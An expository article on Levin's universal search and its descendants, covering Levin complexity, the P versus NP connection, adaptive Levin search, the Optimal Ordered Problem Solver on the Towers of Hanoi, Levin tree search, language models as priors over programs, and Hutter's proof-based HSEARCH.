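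Suppose a program of length $l$ needs $t$ steps to produce an answer and check it. It succeeds by phase $i=l+\lceil\log_2 t\rceil$. Rounding up adds less than 1, so $2^i$ is less than $2\cdot2^l t$, and the search stops after fewer than $4\cdot2^l t$ steps. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound $2\cdot2^l t$, but that calculation assumes that the program uses exactly the number of steps allotted to it. In general, rounding can add another factor of two.

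For example, a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps succeeds in phase 20. By then the search has taken at most $2^{21}-2=2{,}097{,}150$ steps, about 2,100 times as many as the program alone. A 40-bit program with the same running time succeeds in phase 50, and the bound rises to about $2.25\times10^{15}$ steps. At a million steps a second, the search would take at most about two seconds for the short program and 71 years for the long one.

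### A simpler schedule

In their textbook, Li and Vitányi call the phased algorithm SEARCH and also describe a simpler one, SIMPLE, which has no phases. SIMPLE numbers the programs and gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on. The order of turns begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program $k$ gets every $2^k$-th step, so it completes $t$ steps within the first $2^k t$ steps of the run.

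SIMPLE looks much slower than SEARCH. A prefix-free set can contain 1,024 programs of at most 10 bits, so a 10-bit program may be the 1,000th in the list. SIMPLE then slows it down by a factor of about $2^{1000}$, which has 302 digits, while SEARCH slows it down by a factor of about 2,100.

But SEARCH is a program, so it has a number in SIMPLE's list. If that number is $s$, SIMPLE runs SEARCH every $2^s$-th step and takes at most $2^s$ times as long as SEARCH would alone. Since $s$ doesn't depend on the problem or the program that solves it, Hutter (2002) concludes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that both algorithms have the same asymptotic order, although Li and Vitányi had suggested that SIMPLE was worse. Hutter still recommends SEARCH in practice because $2^s$ is large.

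### Levin complexity

The bound depends on a program's length and running time only through $l+\log_2 t$. The Levin complexity of an answer $y$, given $x$, is the smallest such value:

$$Kt(y\mid x)=\min_p\{\,l(p)+\lceil\log_2 t(p)\rceil : p \text{ produces } y \text{ from } x \text{ in } t(p) \text{ steps}\,\}.$$

If $t$ includes the time for checking, as it does in Levin's account of the search, the search finds $y$ in phase $Kt$. The whole search therefore takes fewer than $2^{Kt+1}$ steps, where $Kt$ is the value for the easiest answer. The answer in the first example has a $Kt$ of at most 20.

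Without an input, $Kt(y)$ measures how hard the string $y$ is to generate. For a string of $n$ bits it is at least $\log_2 n$, because printing the string takes $n$ steps. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) notes that it is at most about $n+\log_2 n$, because a program can contain the whole string and copy it out. This upper limit makes $Kt$ computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. To compute it, one runs the phases until some program prints the string, which the limit guarantees will happen.

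The time needed to construct an $n$-bit prime is also related to the smallest $Kt$ of any $n$-bit prime. If an algorithm constructs an $n$-bit prime in $t$ steps, that prime has a $Kt$ of at most $\log_2 t$ plus a term of order $\log n$. Conversely, if for every $n$ there is an $n$-bit prime with $Kt$ equal to $\lambda_n$, Levin's method constructs one in $2^{\lambda_n}$ steps, up to smaller factors. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) uses this relationship to translate faster constructions into better bounds on $Kt$, and vice versa.

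$Kt$ can rank proofs differently than length does, because a short proof may take an enormous search to find while a longer one follows from a routine method. Levin adds in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, based on a 2021 talk, that $Kt$ applies to single instances. One can therefore ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's theorem, not just how the difficulty of proving theorems grows with their length.

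Suppose that an intermediate result $u$ has a $Kt$ of 20, and that the answer has a $Kt$ of 20 given $u$. Joining the two programs gives a program for the answer with a $Kt$ of about 40, plus some bits to connect them. A direct search may then take more than $10^{12}$ steps. If the builder can check $u$ separately, two searches up to phase 20 are enough and take about 4 million steps in total. A test for partial results can therefore save far more time than a faster test for the final answer.

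### Satisfiability and the P versus NP question

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, because a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody knows whether P and NP are equal.

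If P = NP, some program decides satisfiability in polynomial time. Another program, of some fixed length $l$, can then find a satisfying assignment in polynomial time by setting one variable at a time and using the first program to check that the rest of the formula is still satisfiable. Levin search takes at most $4\cdot2^l$ times as long as running this second program and checking its answer, which is still polynomial because $l$ does not depend on the formula. So if P = NP, anyone can already write down an algorithm that solves satisfiable formulas in polynomial time, without knowing the fast program. The search would be just as fast without a proof that P = NP, although Chedid presents the method as available once someone proves it.

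If a formula is unsatisfiable, the search never stops. A time limit would turn it into a method for deciding satisfiability, but setting that limit requires knowing the polynomial and its constant. Conversely, if any polynomial bounds the search time on satisfiable formulas, stopping at that bound decides satisfiability in polynomial time, so P = NP. The question of whether P = NP is therefore equivalent to whether this algorithm runs in polynomial time on satisfiable formulas.

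Levin published the search in 1973, in the paper that introduced his version of NP-completeness. By his own account, he first saw that Kolmogorov's use of a universal machine to measure information also gave an optimal algorithm for a tiling problem, and hence for every search problem. Kolmogorov found optimality too abstract and was more interested in the fact that all search problems reduce to tiling. Levin wanted to connect the result to popular problems before publishing, and spent years on graph isomorphism and finding small circuits. When he ran into trouble with the Soviet authorities, friends advised him to publish quickly. He submitted several papers in 1972, and Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the optimal search in one of them.

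### What optimality means and what the constant costs

Levin search is optimal up to a constant factor. For every program that solves the problem, there is a constant, the same for every $x$, such that the search takes at most that many times as long as running the program and checking its answer. This guarantee describes how running time grows with the size of the problem, but the constant can be so large that nobody could ever finish the search.

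A program of 100 bytes has 800 bits, so the bound allows a slowdown of about $2.7\times10^{241}$. Suppose the shortest fast program for satisfiability had this length. Trying all assignments of $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ checks, so it would have a better bound than Levin search on formulas with up to about 800 variables, even if P = NP. Hutter warns more generally that asymptotic notation hides such constants, since even $10^{42}$ is $O(1)$.

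Solomonoff was more optimistic. His 1979 notes, *LevinSearch79*, contain the same argument from the Kraft inequality and the same doubling of the time limit. He expected useful programs to need only about 10 bits, which gives a slowdown factor of about 1,000. This assumes a language that already contains the right concepts, and he planned to build that language from earlier solutions. He also assumed that computing power per dollar would double every three years, so it would take thirty years of progress to offset each additional 10 bits.

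Levin also doubts that the constants must be enormous. People prove theorems with brains that evolved for jumping in trees, so he suspects that they have an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He says the difficulty is that every bit the universal machine wastes doubles the time, so it must waste very few. He calls his view of the brain just a feeling, and it is weak evidence, because mathematicians also start with years of training. In his precise version of the question, which remains open, he asks whether every algorithm for a complete search problem, such as colouring graphs with three colours, allows a tenfold speed-up on infinitely many instances.

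### Weighing length against time differently

Levin search treats one extra bit of program length as equivalent to a doubling of running time. A designer may weigh the two differently, favoring short programs when the goal is the shortest possible description of a string, or fast ones when the program will run thousands of times.

In *Frontier Search*, Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues let the builder choose a function $\psi(i,\tau)$ that assigns a score to step $\tau$ of program $i$. The algorithm keeps a list containing the next step of each program it has started and the first step of one new program. It always executes the step with the lowest score and stops when a program prints the answer.

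$\psi$ must meet two requirements. First, every step of every program must eventually run. Second, $\psi$ must never fall as a program runs longer, and a later program's first step must not have a lower $\psi$ than an earlier program's first step. If both hold, the algorithm finds the solution with the lowest $\psi$. The table compares five choices of $\psi$. The last column gives the number of steps the search needs if program 20 prints the answer at its 1,000th step.

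| Cost $\psi(i,\tau)$ | Steps to reach a solution | Program 20, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $2^i\tau$ | at most $2^i\tau$ | at most 1.05 billion |
| $i\tau$ | at most $i\tau\log_2(i\tau)$ | at most 286,000 |
| $\tau(i+\tau)$ | grows at least as $\tau^2$ | about 7.1 million |
| $i-1/\tau$ | runs program 1 forever unless it halts | never reached |
| $\tau-1/i$ | runs each program for one step | never reached |

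The quantity $i\tau$ is close to Levin's original criterion. If the numbering lists all bit strings by length, program $i$ has length $l \approx \log_2 i$, so $i\tau$ is about $2^l\tau$. But these strings do not form a prefix-free code, so the fractions $2^{-l}$ add up to 1 for each length separately. The total search time therefore also grows with the number of lengths reached, which produces the additional logarithm.

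Choosing the step with the lowest cost also takes time. With $n$ programs in the list, each choice needs about $\log_2 n$ operations, so scheduling takes a growing share of the running time as the list grows. For costs of the form $\eta_i\tau$, where each step of program $i$ adds a fixed amount $\eta_i$, Sun and colleagues give an approximate version of the algorithm whose average scheduling time per step stays constant.

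The builder can also leave out some programs. Removing half of the programs of every length and giving their time to the rest halves the search time, as does making the solution one bit shorter. To cut the search time by a factor of 1,000, the builder has to exclude 99.9% of the programs and still keep one that works. Instead of excluding programs, the builder can give some of them less time, using weights chosen by hand or learned from earlier problems.

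### Where the search fails

Some problems have no suitable check. Hutter's examples include reinforcement learning and the yes-or-no form of satisfiability, where a program that prints "no" gives nothing to test. Such problems require some other assurance, such as a proof that the program is correct. The search also depends on $g$ being right, since it returns the first output that passes, even if that output passes only because of an error in the test.

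Levin search can be slower than a known algorithm when answers take too long to check. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices, which takes on the order of $n^{2.81}$ steps with Strassen's algorithm. Even if an algorithm existed that took only order $n^2\log n$ steps, Levin search could not benefit from it, because it would have to check many candidate products, and each check would take at least order $n^{2.81}$ steps with the methods Hutter knew of in 2002.

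The answer may also have no program that is both short and fast. If the only solution is a random 1,000-bit key, and $x$ gives no usable information about it, the key's $Kt$ is at least about 1,000. Levin search is then no better than trying every key, but it isn't much worse, because its list of programs includes ones that contain the key and ones that try every key.

### How hard it is to compute Kt

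The obvious way to compute the $Kt$ of an $n$-bit string is to run the phases, which can take more than $2^n$ steps. Kolmogorov thought that searching for short, fast programs might be the right problem for proving that some searches need exponential time. Tiling seemed to him too general and factoring too narrow, and Levin still agrees with him.

Brandt (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved without any unproved assumption that no deterministic algorithm can take a string $x$ and a number $k$ and decide in linear time whether $Kt(x)$ is at most $k$. This is far short of an exponential lower bound, and even ruling out polynomial time remains an open problem. Brandt considers that problem promising because the known obstacles to proving other lower bounds do not apply to it.

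Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, obtained stronger results for a related measure that allows a program to guess, provided that every sequence of guesses leads either to the right string or to an announced failure. They proved that certain powerful classes of algorithms, including some that run in exponential time, cannot estimate this measure or a randomised version of it. These results do not carry over to $Kt$.

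Under Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time, a string $x$ contains as much information about $y$ as $y$ does about $x$, up to a logarithmic term. Ronneburger proved in 2004 that this symmetry fails for $Kt$. Factoring illustrates why one would expect this. Two primes can be multiplied quickly. Their product also determines the primes, but as far as anyone knows, recovering them takes a long computation. So $x$ can greatly shorten a search for $y$ even when $y$ is almost no help in finding $x$.

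### Can any search avoid the factor of 2^l?

In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) claims that a "conservation law" limits how far any search of a certain kind can improve on Levin's factor. The task is to find a program that generates a given sequence $s$. Candidate programs have a fixed structure with several fields, each with $d$ possible values. The search proposes candidates and learns only each one's score, which depends on how much of $s$ it reproduces.

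The difficulty comes from coupled fields, which leave the score unchanged until all of them change together. If $\kappa$ fields are coupled, $(d-1)^\kappa$ combinations change all of them, and in the worst case the search must try every such combination to find the one that raises the score. With $d=54$, as in Silva's main application, five coupled fields give about 418 million combinations.

The builder can re-encode the problem so that fewer fields are coupled, but describing the new encoding also takes bits. Under conditions stated in the paper, Silva proves that

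$$\text{bits of structure}+\log_2(\text{candidates scored})\;\ge\;\frac{\log_2(d-1)}{\log_2 d}\,K(s)-O(\log N),$$

where $N$ is the length of the sequence. For $d=54$ the fraction is 0.995. Each bit of structure thus halves the remaining search at best, and without any structure the search must score almost $2^{K(s)}$ candidates. This would match the factor $2^l$ in Levin's bound for a shortest program.

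The law assumes that the score records only whether a candidate reproduces the whole sequence. It also assumes that exactly one program generates the sequence, and that describing that program takes as many bits as picking a candidate at random. Finding the program is then like guessing a random number when the only reply is right or wrong, so a bound close to the number of possibilities is unsurprising. The re-encoding must also preserve the scores, the coupling and the single solution. Silva leaves open whether the law holds for re-encodings that create several solutions.

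A search needs far fewer candidates when the score gives partial credit. For 20 fields with two values each, Silva calculates the average number of candidates that the best score-only search needs. The average is about 524,000 if all 20 fields are coupled, 63 if the score responds to blocks of five fields, and 11 if it responds to single fields.

In the inequality that Silva calls a budget for each instance, only $K(s)$ is specific to one sequence. The number of candidates is a worst case over all scores with the same coupling, so a search that happens to try the right program first can finish after one candidate without contradicting the theorem. The theorem is also about the number of candidates, not running time.

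The most important restriction is that the search may not examine the sequence. Silva includes Levin search among the methods that see only the score. That is correct if Levin search only generates programs and tests them, but in the version described above every program also receives the input $x$, which here is the sequence. This can make a large difference, as in Silva's example of a family of sequences in which $k$ fields encode a hidden binary number. A search by score tests $(2^k+1)/2$ candidates on average, but a program can compute the number from the first term of the sequence with a few arithmetic operations per field. A single program of fixed length does this for every $k$, so Levin search with the sequence as input takes polynomial time in $k$. For large $k$, it needs far fewer steps than the number of candidates a search by score must test.

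Silva also built a search system, which found a program that both compresses the data and predicts unseen terms for 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences. These include the centre column of Rule 30, a simple cellular automaton with chaotic behaviour, for which the system found a program of 74.5 bits within its ten-minute limit. There are more than $10^{22}$ bit strings of that length, but the system searches only restricted families of programs. Silva had also used Rule 30 while developing the system. As Silva acknowledges, the experiment does not measure the exponential growth in search time, because the recorded times mostly reflect the order in which the system tries its methods.

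Reading the data does not always help, however. Silva proves another limit, which assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this assumption, every polynomial-time method, whatever it examines, fails on almost all sequences in a family, even though each has a short, fast program.

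## Shortening the search with prior knowledge and earlier solutions

Levin search can take about $2^l$ times as long as the best program, where $l$ is that program's length in bits. This length depends on the programming language. For example, if the language has a short instruction for sorting a list, programs that sort lists are shorter. Someone who knows what kind of answer to expect can therefore speed up the search by giving likely programs short codes.

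Any probabilities $P(p)$ can replace the length-based shares $2^{-l}$, because the bound only requires the programs' shares of the time to add up to at most 1. The search sets a time limit $T$, runs each program $p$ for up to $P(p)\,T$ steps, and doubles $T$ until some program succeeds. If a program $p$ needs $t$ steps to produce and check its answer, the search takes fewer than $4t/P(p)$ steps, by the same argument as before.

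In the earlier example, a search running a million steps a second could take 71 years to find a 40-bit program that needs 1,000 steps. If the builder raises the program's probability from $2^{-40}$ to $2^{-20}$, the time limit falls to 36 minutes. Other programs must then lose probability, but if the builder averages the new distribution with the old one, every program keeps at least half its old probability. Each program's time limit therefore at most doubles from its old value, and the search still finds the 40-bit program within 72 minutes.

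*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) calls the distribution $P$ the bias of the search. A bias-optimal search spends no more time on any program than the program's probability times the total search time. More generally, a search is $n$-bias-optimal if, for every time limit $T_{\max}$, it solves within that limit any problem that some program $p$ solves in at most $P(p)\,T_{\max}/n$ steps. The ideal is $n=1$, and the doubling search above is 4-bias-optimal.

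Bias-optimality is relative to a given distribution, so a search with a terrible distribution can be bias-optimal and still run for longer than a human lifetime. The elapsed time may be the only sign that the distribution is bad. If an $n$-bias-optimal search has failed after $T_{\max}$ steps, then $t/P$ exceeds $T_{\max}/n$ for every program that solves the problem. Either all solutions are slow or the distribution gives the fast ones too little probability, and we cannot tell which from the failure alone.

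### Languages for one kind of problem

In papers from 1995 and 1997, Schmidhuber used a randomised variant of Levin search to find programs that write the weights of a neural network. One task was to learn from three examples how to count the ones in a string of 100 bits, which cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs* re-creates. A network that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results can do this if all 100 weights are 1. Infinitely many other sets of weights also fit the three examples, but most of them need a long program that lists each weight separately, while a short loop can write 100 ones. The task suits the method well because the correct answer is also one of the simplest. Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber later replaced the general-purpose instructions with frequency coefficients in *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*. A few of these coefficients can describe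 a smooth pattern across many weights.

*Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA* (Wiering and Schmidhuber, 1996) applies Levin search to mazes in which the agent cannot see its position. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) gives the details for a maze with 952 free squares. The agent can sense only whether the square ahead, to its left or to its right is free. Eight of its nine instructions make it walk until one of these conditions holds and then, in most cases, turn. The ninth repeats part of the program.

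Levin search found a four-instruction program that follows the shortest path, which is 127 steps long. The agent walks to the fifth consecutive opening on its left and turns left, and does this six times. The program has probability $2.65\times10^{-7}$, so $t/P$ is about 480 million, but the search took only 97 million steps because programs that hit a wall stopped early. Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values from experience, did not reach the goal within a billion steps when its observations were limited. When given the agent's exact position, it needed about 695,000 steps, far fewer than Levin search. So searching through programs helped because the agent's observations were ambiguous and the maze had a short, repetitive solution.

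The language need not be universal. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber let a "program" be a parameter setting, a complete solver or the seed of a random number generator. Seeds help when an algorithm's running time depends heavily on luck. Suppose an algorithm takes 1 second in half of its runs and 1,024 seconds in the other half, for an average of 512.5 seconds. If the search gives seed number $k$ a share $2^{-k}$ of the time, it takes 2 seconds when seed 1 is fast, 4 seconds when seed 2 is the first fast one, and so on. The average is 12 seconds. If the algorithm always takes the same time, searching over seeds this way doubles the running time.

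Schaul and Schmidhuber also combined two satisfiability solvers. One is fast on satisfiable formulas but never stops on unsatisfiable ones, while the other handles both kinds more slowly. The slower solver gets a third of the time, the first seed of the fast solver gets another third, and its remaining seeds share the rest. On 100 formulas with 250 variables, half of them unsatisfiable, the combination was slower than a perfect choice of solver and seed by a roughly constant factor. For unsatisfiable formulas, however, the method has to accept the slower solver's answer without checking it.

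If a language contains a program that solves the problem, the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best such program. Schaul and Schmidhuber therefore argue that a poorly designed language can never be catastrophic, but the search never ends if the language contains no solution. They suggest keeping a universal language as a fallback, with longer codes for its programs. Restricting the language reduces the slowdown but makes it more likely that the language lacks a solution.

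### When earlier successes mislead the search

The search can also adjust its bias after each solved problem. Adaptive Levin search, which Wiering and Schmidhuber introduced in 1996, keeps a probability for each instruction at each position in the program. When a program succeeds, the method raises the probability of each instruction the program used from $P$ to $P+\gamma(1-P)$ and multiplies the probabilities of the alternatives at that position by $1-\gamma$. The learning rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

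With nine equally likely instructions and $\gamma=0.32$, one success raises the probability of the instruction used at each position from 0.11 to 0.40. A successful sequence of four instructions therefore becomes about 160 times as likely. Any sequence that differs from it at all four positions becomes about a fifth as likely as before.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested this in a smaller maze with seven goals at increasing distances. Plain Levin search needed 27.8 million steps to find all seven. Adaptive Levin search, starting from equal probabilities, needed 650,000 with the best of 95 learning rates. For the four nearest goals alone, adaptation slowed the search from 8,700 steps to 12,900.

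The fifth and sixth goals show that learning from one solution can make a later one harder to find. The simplest programs for the two goals begin with the same three instructions. The last instruction is to walk until blocked and turn right for the fifth goal, and a jump for the sixth. Learning the fifth solution therefore makes the jump less likely in the position where the sixth solution uses it.

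To correct such mistakes, Schmidhuber and colleagues added the success-story algorithm. It records the time and the total reward at a series of checkpoints. At each new checkpoint, it compares the average reward per step since the last recorded checkpoint with the average since the one before. If the more recent average is not higher, the algorithm undoes all changes to the probabilities since the last recorded checkpoint and repeats the comparison with earlier checkpoints. A long search without reward lowers the recent average, so the algorithm eventually removes a bias that has become harmful.

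With this safeguard, the agent reached all the goals within 100 million steps at every learning rate tested. Without it, the agent failed at many rates when it carried its probabilities over from one set of goals to the next. In that setting, 63 changes remained at the end with the safeguard and 996 without it. But the safeguard evaluates each change by a single history, so it may discard a useful change when reward per step falls only because the next goal is harder to reach.

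### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Adaptive Levin search records which instructions worked in which positions and changes their probabilities by a fixed rule. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) instead stores each successful program permanently. Later programs can call it or edit a copy of it. For each new task, OOPS proceeds as follows.

1. Set a time limit $T$.
2. Spend up to $T/2$ on programs that begin with the most recent solution, testing them only on the new task.
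3. Spend up to $T/2$ on programs written from scratch, testing them on all tasks so far.
4. If nothing succeeds, double $T$ and return to step 2. Otherwise store the successful program.

Step 2 can skip the old tasks because of how OOPS builds programs. A program is a sequence of tokens, each standing for an instruction, and it runs while OOPS is still writing it. OOPS adds a token only when execution runs past the end of the existing code. The stored program solved the old tasks without running past its end, so tokens added there can't run on those tasks.

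Many programs share a beginning, or prefix, and OOPS runs each prefix only once before trying its continuations. A prefix may run for up to $T$ times the product of its tokens' probabilities. If it exceeds this limit or causes an error, OOPS returns to the last point where it had an untried token and restores the memory to its state at that point. To make this possible, OOPS saves the old value of each memory cell before the program changes it. Restoring these values takes no longer than the run that changed them.

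A running prefix can also change the probabilities of the tokens that follow it, which lets OOPS search for better ways to search while it searches for solutions. These changes end when OOPS abandons the prefix, so they don't affect the search among other programs.

Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal. Dividing the time between old and new code, doubling the time limit and restoring the memory each slow the search by a factor of 2. As with Levin search, rounding up the time limit can add another factor of 2. For real computers, he expects a factor below 100. In a preprint, Schmidhuber had called OOPS the fastest general way to solve a series of tasks "in a quite pragmatic sense". In the published paper, he claims optimality only in "a certain sense", which fits the theorem better because it covers optimality only relative to searches with the same bias.

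### Learning the Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of $n$ disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, over a billion for 30 disks, but a short recursive program can generate it. The program moves the upper $n-1$ disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others on top of it.

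With 71 instructions to choose from, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber therefore gave it 30 easier tasks first, along with two more instructions, for writing ones and twos. In the $n$th task, the program had to write $k$ ones followed by $k$ twos, for every $k$ up to $n$. OOPS solved the first five tasks by repeatedly extending its code, which grew long and clumsy. After about 0.3 days, it found a new five-token program that solved the remaining 25 tasks.

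On the Hanoi tasks, which came next, OOPS took more than a day to find a program for two disks. After about three days it found a ten-token program for three disks that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. The full series of 60 tasks, up to 30 disks, took four days and 679 billion steps, of which 33 billion were spent executing the 30-disk solution.

The ten-token program begins with three tokens that raise the probabilities of all the instructions in the earlier program for ones and twos, but it does not call that program. The other seven tokens open a recursive procedure, swap two pegs, call the procedure, move a disk, swap two pegs, call the procedure again and close it. The instructions that open, call and close a procedure also appear in the earlier program, so the first three tokens make them easier to find.

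Schmidhuber had also raised the probabilities of six instructions by hand before the Hanoi tasks, including the one that makes a stored program's instructions more likely. The table gives the probability of guessing the solution with and without these increases. Schmidhuber reports three of the values. The other, for reuse with equal starting probabilities, follows from his rule for raising probabilities.

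| Tokens to guess | Equal starting probabilities | Six instructions raised by hand |
|---|---|---|
| The seven Hanoi tokens alone | $9\times10^{-14}$ | $4.5\times10^{-14}$ |
| All ten, reusing the earlier program | $2.5\times10^{-17}$ | $9.3\times10^{-11}$ |

With the probabilities Schmidhuber raised by hand, reuse makes the solution about 2,000 times as likely. He estimates a speed-up of roughly 1,000 times, which cuts the search from several years to a few days. But if all tokens had started with equal probabilities, the ten-token program would be about 3,600 times less likely than the seven tokens alone. OOPS benefited from its earlier solution because Schmidhuber had already raised the probabilities of the tokens needed to reuse it.

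The instruction set also included ready-made instructions for building a recursive procedure that stops at zero, for moving a disk, and for swapping pegs. Schmidhuber notes that restricting the language to seven suitable instructions would raise the solution's probability to $1.2\times10^{-6}$. OOPS could then solve the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without first solving easier tasks.

The order of the tasks is also prior knowledge, because OOPS does not generate useful intermediate tasks. Solving a badly chosen series can take longer than solving the final task alone. As the store of programs grows, new programs also need longer code to pick out the useful parts. Backtracking requires undoing everything a program did, so OOPS works in a simulation but loses some of its guarantees with a physical robot.

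### Searching over actions with a learned policy

For a puzzle, one can search directly over sequences of moves. Levin tree search, introduced in 2018, uses a policy, typically a neural network trained on other puzzles, that gives each possible move a probability. Each node in the search tree is a sequence of moves. Its probability $\pi$ is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and its depth $d$ is the number of moves. The algorithm always expands the node with the lowest $d/\pi$ by adding a new node for each move possible from there.

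If the easiest solution has cost $c=d/\pi$, the algorithm expands at most $c$ nodes before finding it. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, sketch the proof. Going deeper never lowers a node's cost, so every node expanded before the solution is found has cost at most $c$. The end of each branch in the expanded tree therefore has depth at most $c\pi$, where $\pi$ is its own probability, and the path to it contains at most that many nodes. No branch end lies on the path to another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the total number of nodes is at most $c$. The argument is the same as for Levin search, with moves in place of program bits.

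Suppose each position allows four moves and the solution is 20 moves long. If all moves are equally likely, the bound is $20\cdot4^{20}$, or about 22 trillion expansions. If the policy gives each right move a probability of 0.8, the bound is about 1,735. If it gives 19 of the right moves a probability of 0.8 but the other only 0.001, the bound rises to about 1.4 million. If it gives any of them a probability of 0, the algorithm never finds the solution.

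The builder can guard against such errors by mixing a uniform distribution over moves into the policy with a weight of 1%. Every move then has a probability of at least 0.0025, and a solution that the policy already favoured takes at most 22% more search to find.

As with Levin search, Levin tree search would need far less work to find a long solution in two parts than to find it whole, if it could recognise the halfway point. To exploit this, rerooting variants start further searches at nodes inside the tree. They have to divide the effort among many such nodes because they cannot identify which ones are on the way to a solution. Other variants get the policy from context models instead of a neural network.

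### Language models as distributions over programs

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, so it also assigns a probability to every program or chain of reasoning that can be written as text. Achille and Soatto propose using these probabilities to bias a universal search on problems where a checker can test the answer.

A theorem extends Levin's guarantee to systems that make random choices. For any distribution $P$ over programs from which one can sample, some solver takes at most $C/P(p)$ times as long as program $p$, where the constant $C$ accounts for the overhead of simulating $p$ and does not depend on the problem instance. But the theorem also holds for programs generated by coin flips, so it gives no reason to expect that a particular language model assigns useful programs a high probability.

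The solver must also choose how to divide its time among attempts. Suppose a model finishes in 10 steps with probability 0.99 and otherwise runs forever. Waiting for each attempt to finish takes infinite expected time, while restarting any attempt that hasn't finished after 10 steps takes about 10.1 steps on average. Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model alone is not an optimal solver and needs a search procedure around it.

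Their main result on learning is that training data speeds up the search by a factor of $2^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the number of bits by which training shortens the code of the solution. The code length is $-\log_2 P$, so this restates the factor $1/P$. In Silva's bound, too, each bit of structure at best halves the search. If training makes the solution 1,024 times as likely, $\Delta$ is 10 and the search takes 1/1,024 of the time.

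If one fixed process generates the training examples and the new solution independently, the examples can help only by providing information about that process. So $\Delta$ cannot exceed the length of the process's shortest description, up to small terms. If the process is simple, the speed-up is limited, however many examples there are.

To get a speed-up that keeps growing, Achille and Soatto assume that two long stretches of text share an amount of information that grows as a power $\beta$ of their length. There is empirical support for this in natural language, but no proof. From it they derive a speed-up, for a solution of $L$ tokens after training on $n$ tokens, of about

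$$L^{\beta}-\beta\,\frac{L}{n^{1-\beta}}\ \text{ bits.}$$

With $\beta=0.8$, they estimate that solutions of 10,000 tokens need about 100,000 training tokens, an estimate they consider too low for training from scratch. This estimate does not follow from the formula, which gives a speed-up at 100,000 training tokens that is 800 bits short of its maximum of about 1,585 bits. Reducing the shortfall to less than one bit takes about $10^{20}$ training tokens.

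The factor $2^{\Delta}$ applies for negative $\Delta$ too. If training makes the solution 1,024 times less likely, the search takes 1,024 times as long. To detect this in a language model without running the search, a builder can take problems with known solutions that were not in the training data and calculate $t/P$ for those solutions before and after training. The search might find a different solution first, so $t/P$ gives only an upper estimate of the search time.

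## Using proofs where answers cannot be checked

Levin search and its descendants stop when a candidate passes a test. There is no quick test for a policy that has to act well over a whole lifetime. The obvious test is to follow the policy and add up its rewards, but Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines* that this uses up the agent's entire life. The agent would have no time left to benefit from the result. In the maze experiments, the researchers could return the agent to the start after each attempt, but an agent in an unknown environment may get no second attempt. The agent also cannot calculate the policy's value in advance, because no program can compute exact values under the universal mixture.

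We may still be able to prove something about the policy, for example that its value is at least 0.6. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof of $n$ bits in about $n^2$ steps, however long the policy would run. One proof can also cover infinitely many inputs or histories, which no series of tests can do. But someone has to find the proof first, and some true statements have no proof.

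### An algorithm for all well-defined problems

Suppose a builder wants the output of a correct but slow program $p^*$ for an input $x$. Another program may give the same outputs much faster, but a few tests cannot show that the two always agree. In 2002, Hutter published an algorithm that searches for proofs of such agreement while computing the answer. The algorithm, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, runs three processes in parallel.

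1. The proof enumerator gets 10% of the time. It goes through all proofs and looks for those that establish two facts about a pair of programs $p$ and $t_p$. The program $p$ must give the same output as $p^*$ on every input, and the number $t_p(x)$ must never be smaller than the number of steps $p$ takes on $x$. The enumerator adds each such pair to a list.
2. The evaluator also gets 10%. It calculates the time bounds on the list for the actual input $x$. It works on all of them in parallel, as Levin search does with programs, and gives each pair a share $2^{-l(p)-l(t_p)}$ of its time, where $l$ is length in bits. It keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far.
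3. The runner gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each run starts afresh, with whichever program has the lowest bound at that moment. The first program is $p^*$ itself. As soon as a run finishes, HSEARCH prints the output and stops.

Without the evaluator, all the correct programs would have to run in parallel, and the best one would get only a tiny share of the time. Evaluating a time bound often takes far less computation than running the program. If a program takes at most $2n^3$ steps on an input of size $n$, the evaluator only has to calculate $2n^3$.

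Hutter proved that, for every program $p$ with the required proof,

$$\text{time of HSEARCH on }x\;\le\;5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot\text{time}(t_p)+c_p.$$

Here $\text{time}(t_p)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound $t_p(x)$. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on $p$ but not on $x$. Nobody needs to know $p$, its time bound or the proof in advance.

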